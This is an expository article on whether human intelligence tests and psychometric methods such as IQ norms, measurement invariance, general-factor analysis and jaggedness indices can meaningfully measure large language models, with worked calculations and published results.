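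Modern tests compare people with others of their own age instead. The publisher first gives the test to a large sample of the population, which is called norming, then sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z

An IQ of 130 therefore means a z-score of 2, which is higher than the scores of about 97.7% of people. An IQ gives a position within a group, not an amount of anything. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which compares younger and older people, warns that an IQ reflects performance relative to people of the same age. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old who both have an IQ of 100 may get quite different numbers of questions right.

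The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV) has ten main subtests, which cover verbal comprehension, working memory, perceptual reasoning and processing speed. Adding up people's scores on such different tests makes sense because the scores correlate. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

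This correlation also affects the conversion into IQ points. Suppose each pair of the ten subtests correlates at 0.5, and someone scores one standard deviation above average on all ten. Their z-scores add up to 10. The standard deviation of such totals is

√(10 + 10 × 9 × 0.5) ≈ 7.4

so the total has a z-score of 10 / 7.4 ≈ 1.35, or an IQ of 120. If the subtests didn't correlate at all, the standard deviation would be only √10 ≈ 3.2, and the same ten results would give an IQ of 147, because few people would do well on everything. The table that turns marks into an IQ therefore depends on how abilities go together in people. It would misjudge members of a group in which they go together differently.

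### Models on an adult intelligence scale

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models as much of the WAIS-IV as they could. The verbal questions cover definitions, general knowledge and what two things have in common. The working memory subtests involve repeating digits, reordering letters and numbers, and mental arithmetic. Only the six models that accept images took the perceptual subtests, which involve completing patterns or noticing what is missing from a picture, such as a woman's shadow. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

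These are some of the results, in IQ-style points:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | not tested |

The researchers could not calculate a full IQ for any model because the calculation requires the processing speed subtests, in which people copy symbols and search for targets under a time limit.

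GPT-4o's verbal score was at the 99.7th percentile and its perceptual score at the 0.3rd. On a bell curve, these percentiles lie about 2.75 standard deviations above and below the average:

verbal: 100 + 15 × 2.75 ≈ 141

perceptual: 100 − 15 × 2.75 ≈ 59

(The published 58 differs only because of rounding.) The average of 141 and 58 is 99.5, almost the same as an ordinary adult's score, but an ordinary adult is about average at both kinds of task. GPT-4o did better than nearly everyone on one and worse than nearly everyone on the other. Including its working memory score of 150 would raise the average to 116 without any change in the model.

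An 83-point gap would be extremely rare in a person. If two scores correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a gap of 83 is about 5.5 standard deviations. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that 0.2% of the norming sample had a gap as large as GPT-4o's. They give the same figure for gaps of 64 and 89 points, so 0.2% is probably the lowest value in the manual's table.

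The very high working memory scores should be read with some caution, because the models had the digits in front of them in the prompt and could copy them. A person hears each string of digits once and has to hold it in mind, and only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can repeat nine. The researchers acknowledge that converting the test to text gave the models an advantage in some cases. In others it put them at a disadvantage, because the text version kept spoken instructions such as "Listen", and some models replied "Okay, I'm listening!" without doing the task.

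Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, present WAIS-IV scores for six of the 2024 models. The scores match the earlier ones almost exactly, so they don't amount to an independent repeat. The new part is the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 questions in nine subtests modelled on the human ones but reaching much greater difficulty. Its number strings, for example, run to 1,600 items. These are some of the scores of three Google models, in per cent:

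| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing definitions of words | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Reversing strings of numbers | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Balancing scales, described in text | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing patterns | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

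Across the whole benchmark, after adjusting for question difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 52 times the odds of answering correctly that Gemini 1.5 Flash had. Multiplying the odds by 52 raises a 50% chance of success to about 98%.

The researchers think the slower progress with pictures may reflect a basic limit of how developers build models. Their table makes this less convincing, because Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 scales problems right in both the text and picture versions. They also describe perceptual organisation as "largely stagnant", although the score for finding missing parts rose by 26 points. That subtest is still one of the model's two weakest.

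Despite its name, the AIQ does not give an IQ. The researchers compare models with other models and report no human scores on the new questions, so readers cannot tell whether 80% on the patterns would be good or bad for a person.

### Rankings based on puzzles

Several websites rank chatbots by IQ using puzzles in the style of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. A typical puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker must use the pattern to choose the missing shape. These rankings have the same problem as the average of 141 and 58, but more severely, because they use only one kind of task.

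On a WAIS-IV subtest, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. GPT-4o scored 19 for general knowledge and 1 for completing patterns. Converted to IQ points, these are

100 + 15 × (19 − 10) / 3 = 145

100 + 15 × (1 − 10) / 3 = 55

GPT-4o would have scored like a genius on a quiz but like someone who needs constant help on pattern puzzles. For people, a pattern test alone is a reasonable shortcut because it predicts their other abilities fairly well.

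The choice of puzzles matters too. In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered nine out of ten IQ-style questions, including some with pictures. Ten questions are too few for a precise score, and they can't give an IQ without norms, but the result contrasts sharply with GPT-4o's performance on the WAIS-IV patterns.

Some rankings use a second set of questions that their makers have never put online. This is an improvement because it limits contamination. If a model scores 130 on public puzzles and 115 on private ones, it may have memorised some of the public answers, though the private puzzles might also be harder.

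Using unpublished questions doesn't correct the norms either. If the people who try an online test average 110 on a proper IQ test, but the website sets their average at 100, it will understate everyone else's IQ. A model can still become familiar with the kind of puzzle, as with ARC Prize's private tasks.

### What has to be the same in both groups

Psychologists ran into a similar problem when they moved tests between countries and languages. A vocabulary question might be harder in translation, so that people with equal ability get different marks. To compare two groups, a test must have measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

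F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ (xi) is the ability behind it, y is a given level of that ability, g is the group and F describes how likely each score is. The equation means that once you know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. People and models of equal ability must therefore have the same expected score.

A simple version treats each score as

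X = α + λξ + ε

where α is the score expected of someone with average ability, λ is how much the score rises with ability, and ε is chance. For the test to be invariant, α and λ must be the same for both groups.

Contamination changes both. Imagine a test of 20 questions on which people with average ability get 10 right, and each extra standard deviation of ability adds 3. A model has seen 8 of the questions in training and remembers the answers. It has to solve only the other 12, or 60% of the test, so its expected score is

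8 + 0.6 × (10 + 3ξ) = 14 + 1.8ξ

If the model has exactly average ability, it will get about 14 right. An examiner who used the line for people would solve 14 = 10 + 3ξ, get ξ ≈ 1.33, and give the model an IQ of 120 instead of 100. Each standard deviation of ability also adds 1.8 points to the model's score instead of 3. If the model had memorised all 20 answers, its score would not depend on its ability at all.

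A model can break the condition without having seen any of the questions. In The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that tests for people assume nobody has memorised large parts of the internet. General knowledge questions are useful in an intelligence test because most people meet roughly similar facts, and those who learn more easily remember more of them. That assumption doesn't hold for a model trained on a large part of the web.

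Gemini Nano, the smallest model in the 2024 study, got the top score of 19 for general knowledge but only 1 for explaining how two things are alike. If the two subtests correlated at 0.5, people who scored 19 on the first would score about 14.5 on the second, on average. Nano also repeated nine digits forwards but could reverse only three.

Direct tests of invariance have mostly used personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers routinely check for invariance when they use a questionnaire with a different group of people, and that it can't be assumed for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with statements describing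 a trait and with statements describing its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits that researchers find in people's answers.

That is good evidence that a test can work for people but not for models. It doesn't show that this is true of intelligence tests, because agreeing with everything doesn't help a model complete a pattern.

A proper check would need a representative sample of models, and nobody knows what that would be. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers haven't settled whether one model corresponds to an individual or to a whole population, since it can answer as many different characters. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are versions of a few originals. Until someone solves this, giving a model an IQ is unsupported, though it hasn't been shown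 to be wrong.

### Why some researchers still use the tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving models human tests and develop new tests for models instead. They compare a model's IQ to the reading from a heart monitor strapped to a robot's arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues are interested in models' relative strengths and weaknesses, so they don't need the scores to mean everything they mean in people. They compare models to hawks, whose eyesight is impressive but highly specialised. Their test usefully showed that in 2024, when models were passing professional exams, most of them could hardly complete a simple visual pattern. That finding doesn't depend on an IQ, or even on norms, because the models got so few questions right.

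Fang and colleagues defend a more limited use of psychology. They use the list of human abilities as a guide to what to test, without assuming that a model's abilities have the same structure or develop in the same order. This seems sensible, because a tester without such a list might never think to check whether a model can keep track of what someone else can see.

Another reply, from the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt, is that a benchmark can rank models reliably even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests from scratch, the models' scores changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues present Hardt's argument as the main alternative to their own, and accept it for models trained on the same data. But people and language models have learned from very different material, so the order of a person and a model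 on one test may not hold on the next.

### Whether models have a general factor

Even if human norms don't apply, models might have a general factor of their own. Researchers can look for one by treating each model as if it were a person and each benchmark as a subtest. They then calculate how strongly the scores correlate and look for a weighted total, called the first principal component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If each pair of k tests correlates at r, this component captures a share of

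(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 12 tests that correlate at 0.5, the share is 54%. If they didn't correlate at all, it would be only 8%.

Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public repository in March 2024. Many were near copies, so they removed models with almost identical results or similar names, which left 591. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the tests correlated positively, and they found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, though each increase in size brought less improvement.

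Later studies have also found a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, both from 2026, used different sets of models and benchmarks. In July 2026 Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, used tasks from psychology experiments instead of benchmarks:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured |
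|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variance in test scores. The higher figures for models partly reflect the choice of tests. The five benchmarks in the 19-model study cover mathematics, programming and exam knowledge, areas that developers all work hard to improve. Hou and colleagues' tasks are more varied and less familiar, and their figure is the lowest.

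The details also vary with the analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard knowledge test, although some of its correlations rest on very few models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor, but also correlations between particular tests that this factor did not explain. For example, models that did well on one test of common sense did slightly worse than expected on a test of resisting popular misconceptions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three separable factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

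Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement. A student who has studied every past exam paper may do well in all subjects without being especially good at solving unfamiliar problems.

### What CogBattery found

Hou and colleagues gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 tasks and compared the results with published data from people. The models came from 23 families and ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters.

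Models' scores on the first component correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of their size, so size accounts for about 64% (0.80 squared) of the variation in those scores. When the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the first component's share of the variation in task scores fell from 39% to 27%. Size therefore explains much, but not all, of what the models' task scores have in common.

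On some tasks, larger models were more like people as well as more capable. In the Stroop task, for example, the test-taker names a colour while ignoring a word for a different colour. The conflict lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points in people and 37 in models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop differed from people's by only about 4 points, which could have been due to chance.

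In the n-back task, the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the one two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7% of ordinary non-matching letters, while models did so for 33%. The nine largest models did no better, averaging about 42%.

Larger models sometimes perform less like people because they are better at a task. Another task requires responding to one colour and holding back for another. People responded when they shouldn't have 21% of the time, while none of the nine largest models ever did. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of all the models were over one human standard deviation from the human average, and larger models weren't consistently closer to it.

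The tasks also correlate differently in models than in people. Repeating digits and the n-back task both test working memory, and they correlate at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. Repeating digits and the Stroop task correlate at 0.06 in people but 0.44 in models. Hou and colleagues tested whether sorting the tasks into five psychological groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, helped predict a new model family's scores. About one in seven random groupings did at least as well. This gives little reason to add up a model's scores in the same groups as a person's, though it can't prove that the groups are meaningless for models.

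These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Hou and colleagues tested none of the models that companies keep private, and 51 of the 54 models they did test answered without reasoning first. The people had done the original tasks, often under time limits, while the models read text versions with earlier material still visible, so some of the differences may come from the format.

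### Why correlated scores do not reveal a single ability

More expensive cars tend to have better brakes and better loudspeakers because manufacturers spend more on both. The quality of the two therefore correlates across cars, even though no part of a car does both jobs and fitting better loudspeakers would not improve the brakes.

Size could have the same effect in models. Suppose that two skills have nothing to do with each other inside a model, but each correlates at 0.8 with size. They will then correlate with each other at

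0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

and an analysis of many models will find a strong general factor. Among models of the same size, the correlation would disappear. Sühr and colleagues raise a similar objection to benchmarks whose makers claim to measure intelligence because the scores agree with other benchmarks. All of them might be measuring how much computing power a developer spent on training.

The range of model sizes makes this worse. The largest model in CogBattery has nearly 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. A sample that mixes tiny and huge models will show that the huge ones are better at almost everything, but this doesn't help much in predicting how two leading models will differ.

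A general factor can exist even when every model has the same serious weakness. Correlation depends on whether models that do better on one test also do better on another, not on how well they do on average. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the pattern of positive correlations no longer held once they included perceptual reasoning. But the verbal and perceptual scores of the six models they tested correlate at about 0.5, much like people's. (The correlation between working memory and perception is close to zero, perhaps because most of the models scored near the top of the working memory scale.) Six models are too few for a firm estimate, but they illustrate the point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the six at both verbal and perceptual tasks, yet its two scores were 64 points apart.

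*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) rightly calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. The same caution applies to people, since psychologists still disagree about what causes the human general factor. With models, researchers can train a copy on one skill and see whether other skills improve. Such improvement would be much better evidence of a shared ability than any correlation across models.

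### What an intelligence test would be measuring

The dispute about IQ stems from a disagreement about what a language model is. Mitchell describes the view that it is a cultural technology, like writing, a library or a market, which gives people access to what others have learned. On this view, giving a model an IQ is a category mistake, just as it would be to give the British Library one because it contains the answers to most general knowledge quizzes.

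The view fits models' vast memories and Gemini Nano's wide knowledge and poor reasoning. The comparison with a library works less well for newly generated problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have looked up the answers to 38 puzzles about balancing scales, and GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games. But Mitchell's examples also include markets, and a market can produce a price that nobody had worked out before. A defender could accept that models solve new problems and still deny that they are individual minds, which makes it harder to say what result would count against the view.

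In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested thinking about a space of possible minds, of which human minds are only one part. A language model might belong elsewhere in that space. Lappin describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues that fits this idea. When people read a passage before judging how natural a sentence sounds, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale. A picture has little or no such effect on people, but it does move models' ratings towards the middle. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can set the picture aside, while a model processes it together with the sentence.

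The unusual model errors in CogBattery also suggest a different kind of mind, but almost any difference between people and models could count as evidence for that. Sühr and colleagues, quoting the psychologist Paul Meehl, want theories to be in "grave danger" of being refuted by evidence. The claim would be easier to refute if it predicted that models will keep making unhuman errors as they improve. Results so far are mixed, since larger models came closer to people on the Stroop task but not on the n-back task. Studdiford and Lupyan found that the content of a problem influences people and models in similar ways, which is another reason not to exaggerate the difference between them.

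Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current models already have general intelligence, though with gaps. No person can do everything, so gaps alone can't rule out general intelligence. Models' broad knowledge supports this position, and so does how quickly some gaps have closed, such as the gap between solving scales problems in text and in pictures. Elementary failures count against it more than gaps in specialist knowledge would, because in people basic skills usually support advanced ones. The general factor might come from size and training, so it doesn't settle the question.

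Even if Chen and his co-authors are right, an IQ of 130 would be the wrong way to express their claim. A system can be generally capable without belonging to the population on which the publisher normed the test, and without having abilities that correlate as people's do.

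## Drawing a profile and measuring its unevenness

A capability profile avoids the main fault of an IQ score because it doesn't average a model's strengths with its weaknesses. But the result still depends on which abilities the profile lists, which people the model is compared with, whether the model may use tools, and whether the scores are combined at the end.

### Choosing the abilities, the people and the tools

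In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues discuss several ways to list abilities. (This is Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, not the Morris who measured how much models memorise.) Lists from psychology usually have ten to twenty headings, such as memory and reasoning. They fit on a page, but they may leave out skills that people lack. A manager also can't easily tell what a low score for working memory means for processing invoices.

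A list of practical skills, such as writing and programming, is easier to apply but can become very long. The European Commission's list has about 14,000 entries, and picking any particular dozen is hard to justify. A profile could also follow the tasks people already give to models. That would help a government that studies employment, but the mix of tasks changes quickly and leaves out uses nobody has tried yet.

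The reference group matters as much here as it did for GPT-4's bar exam. Morris and colleagues suggest either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Experts are the better choice for a question such as whether a model could break into a bank's computers, since most adults can't. With either group, comparing people and models on one scale assumes measurement invariance, which few researchers have checked.

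Tools can change a profile completely, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and people also do better at arithmetic with a calculator. For simplicity, Morris and colleagues compare a model alone with people who have no tools. They acknowledge that both normally work with tools, and that users may experience a different profile from the one in benchmarks, for instance because they write worse prompts than the testers. A profile should also state whether each score counts single attempts or requires every repeated attempt to succeed.

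### The jaggedness index

To put different tasks on one scale, Morris and colleagues convert each score to a z-score and then clip it:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score, μ and σ are people's average and standard deviation on the same task, and C is the clipping limit. If C is 3, for example, any z-score above 3 becomes 3 and any below −3 becomes −3. Without clipping, one task at which a model is far better than people, such as multiplying long numbers, would outweigh all the others.

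The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ ((z′₁ − m)² + (z′₂ − m)² + … + (z′_N − m)²) / N ]

where N is the number of tasks and m is the average of the clipped scores. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model that is equally bad at everything counts as perfectly smooth. The highest possible value is C, which a model reaches if half its scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower one.

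Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition with a maximum score of 15, and its human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME score | z′ | ARC score | z′ | Average z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
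| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores:

Gemini 2.5 Pro: (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50

Gemini 3 Pro: (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91

The newer model was better at both tasks but improved more on the puzzles, so its J was lower. Morris and colleagues describe its abilities as smoother. They offer the numbers only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real profiles to later research.

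The reference group's average scores give a J of 0, because the average z-score on every task is 0. Individual people are less even, with an average J of about 0.4 on two tests that correlate at 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 15 would have a J of 0.91 or more, and about one in 400 would reach 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro would therefore be unusually uneven for a person, but within the human range.

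### How the index depends on its baselines

That comparison with individuals requires a single group of people who took both tests, which the example lacks. Students qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier competition, while the people who solved the grids weren't selected this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores therefore place it well above strong young mathematicians and somewhat below ordinary puzzle-solvers.

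Most adults would solve few AIME problems or none. Compared with them, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which gives

Gemini 2.5 Pro: (3 + 1.02) / 2 = 2.01

Gemini 3 Pro: (3 − 0.47) / 2 ≈ 1.27

Both models now look much more uneven, although their answers are the same as before. The index still falls from one model to the other, but only because their puzzle scores differ. Clipping has made their mathematics scores identical, so Gemini 3 Pro's extra correct answers in mathematics no longer affect the index.

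J can even fall while the real gap widens. Suppose a model's unclipped z-scores are 4 in mathematics and −1 in vision, and its successor's are 8 and 0. The gap has grown from 5 standard deviations to 8, but clipping reduces both mathematics scores to 3, so J falls from 2 to 1.5. A reader who saw only J would conclude that the model was becoming more like people, although its mathematics score was now twice as far from the human mean.

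A test with a maximum score hides growth in the same way. A perfect AIME score has a z-score of (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 ≈ 2.50, so models after Gemini 3 Pro could raise their mathematics z-score by only 0.21, however much they improved. A perfect ARC score has a z-score of 1.57. A model with full marks on both tests would therefore have a J of about 0.47, and would seem uneven only because one test was harder for its human takers than the other.

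Two tasks are also too few to establish a trend. If a third task were added, such as tracing tangled lines, and both models scored −3 on it, J would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would become the more jagged of the two. A trend in J is meaningful only if the list of tasks is long, the same people set the baseline throughout, and nobody chose the tasks with the result in mind. Publishing the unclipped z-scores beside J would let readers see whether a peak was still growing.

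### Floors and averages

One can report the level a system reaches across all its abilities instead of measuring the spread. Levels of AGI, an earlier scheme by Morris and others, does this with grades such as "Emerging", "Competent" and "Expert". Morris and colleagues describe a grade as a floor of general ability, with peaks above it. In their two-task example, the lowest score rose from −1.02 to 0.47, a gain of about 1.5, while the highest rose by only 0.3.

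A floor is informative about jobs that need every ability on the list, but it depends entirely on the weakest entry, so a tester can keep lowering it by adding tasks. Morris and colleagues also warn that anyone who watches only the floor could miss a sudden peak, for example in finding weaknesses in software that runs a power grid. They hypothesize that very uneven systems will tend to work alongside people, who can cover the gaps, while more even ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than workers and then replace them quickly.

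Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use an average instead. Dan Hendrycks had also led the work on MMLU, the 57-subject exam. The new paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of mental abilities, and gives each a weight of 10%:

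| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

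The ten rows are far more useful than the totals. GPT-5 gets full marks in two subjects and zero for storing new memories, the weakness that Mollick also considers hard to repair. This weakness is hard to see in the total, because a model with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% and still be unable to learn anything permanently.

Equal weights are a convention too. A company that wants a model to analyse documents might leave out hearing, speed and memory storage, and GPT-5 would then score 48 out of the remaining 70 points, or 69%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they say the score doesn't directly predict which work AI will automate. The 57% figure is also at least a year old, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since.

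Whether a strength should make up for a weakness depends on the job. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, put this choice into a formula. If θₖ is a system's level in ability k and wₖ is how much that ability matters for the job, with the weights adding up to 1, the system's suitability is

S = (w₁θ₁ᵖ + w₂θ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

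The number p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which punishes low scores more, and for very large negative values of p it gives simply the lowest score. Here are two invented systems on a job that needs two abilities equally:

| Levels in the two abilities | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
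|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The uneven system scores higher only under the ordinary average. That average may suit a task like suggesting slogans, where a brilliant idea makes up for a poor sense of layout, but not driving a lorry, where good hearing doesn't compensate for bad eyesight. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean, which would be zero for GPT-5's ten scores in the table above because one of them, for memory, is zero.

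### Predicting results on new tasks

A profile is most valuable if it lets users predict how a model will do on an untested task. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. An athlete's 85% success rate is little help without knowing how high the bar was. But if she reliably clears two metres and no more, one can predict that she will fail at three.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales to measure the demands of 16,108 test questions. Each scale rates how much of one ability or type of knowledge a question requires, from 0 for none to 5 or more. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated every question on the scales, and the researchers checked its ratings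 against people's.

Two of the scales rate features that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it needs. One rates how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The other rates its volume, because getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right but doesn't need better arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on the questions and plotted how each model's success fell as the demand rose on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which its success drops. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would hide this shortfall, since the model's levels average 2.25 and the question's demands average only 1.25.

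The researchers then trained a program to predict from these ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. It predicted better than programs trained directly on the questions' text, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. This is the best evidence that any of these profiles predicts new results. However, it comes from the researchers who made the scales and covers only benchmark questions and models from early 2025 or before, so it does not yet show whether the profiles can predict performance on whole jobs or the results of late-2026 models.

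Prunty and colleagues tried to apply the method to jobs. They rated 19,535 questions on similar scales and estimated the abilities of six systems, the strongest being Gemini 3.1 Pro. To weight the abilities, they asked workers in six fields, from warehousing to programming, to name the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, the workers imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. After removing careless answers, the researchers had weights from 410 people. Planning, general knowledge, working memory and language received many points for nearly every activity.

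All six systems had similar profiles, scoring highest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and lowest in reasoning about objects and actions. But the scales are not equivalent. Level 4 for memory need not be as hard as level 4 for social understanding, and a lower score for objects may partly reflect a stricter scale. It is safer to compare systems on the same scale. In planning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost two levels above the next best system. Human z-scores allow comparisons between abilities because they measure every ability in the same unit, the spread among people.

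To check their calculations, Prunty and colleagues invented 20 systems with known abilities, simulated the systems' answers and estimated the abilities from those answers. The estimated strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. But the researchers used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to interpret them, so the result shows only that the method works if those assumptions hold. They leave real workplace tasks to future work and recommend using the scores to choose what to try out first. There is even less evidence that J and the ten-ability score predict performance on new tasks, because neither paper tests this.

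### Whether models vary more than people

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills such as judging one's own confidence, knowing what one doesn't know, understanding social norms and planning. The range of scores on each skill averaged 45.27 percentage points among 18 models and 9.44 among people. The researchers conclude that people perform much more consistently.

The two figures are not comparable. The range for models is between the worst and best individual models, while the range for people is between the lowest and highest averages of three groups of 12: engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. Averaging 12 people cancels out most of their differences, and the range of three numbers is usually smaller than the range of 18.

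One can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that individual people and individual models vary equally, with a standard deviation of s, that scores follow a bell curve and that the three groups are equally able. The expected ranges are then

18 models: 3.64s

three averages of 12 people: 1.69 × s / √12 ≈ 0.49s

The models' range would be more than seven times as wide even if models varied no more than people. The actual ratio was 45.27 / 9.44 ≈ 4.8, so the figures don't show that models vary more. They also compare different models on one skill, so they don't measure jaggedness, which is how much one model's abilities differ from skill to skill.

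The scores for groups of skills are more relevant to a profile than the overall scores, which were almost the same for the best model (66.8) and the engineers (66.7). The median model beat the best human group by 27% on social awareness, but even the weakest human group beat the median model by 51% on self-awareness. Part of the self-awareness gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers set people's mark for recognising their own writing at 100% after a pilot test. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5, date from 2025.

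### Scales without human norms

Human norms become less useful as models improve, because a model gets the same clipped score of 3 whether it is slightly better than nearly everyone or far better. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, defines difficulty without human scores. In his test, C-test ONE, a model has to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. These are the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols in order, so the next is M, for magnesium.

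A small reference model, Qwen3-14B, sets the difficulty. The procedure looks for a hint, such as "chemical elements", that lets the reference model continue the sequence correctly. The difficulty in bits is

−log₂(probability of the hint, given the sequence) + log₂(tokens used to find the answer)

for the hint that makes this total smallest. If the reference model considers the hint a one-in-1,000 possibility, that contributes about 10 bits, and if it then writes 1,000 tokens, that contributes another 10. Each extra bit doubles the work of a search that tries hints one after another. The hint makes it possible to confirm the answer to a sequence that no current model can continue without help.

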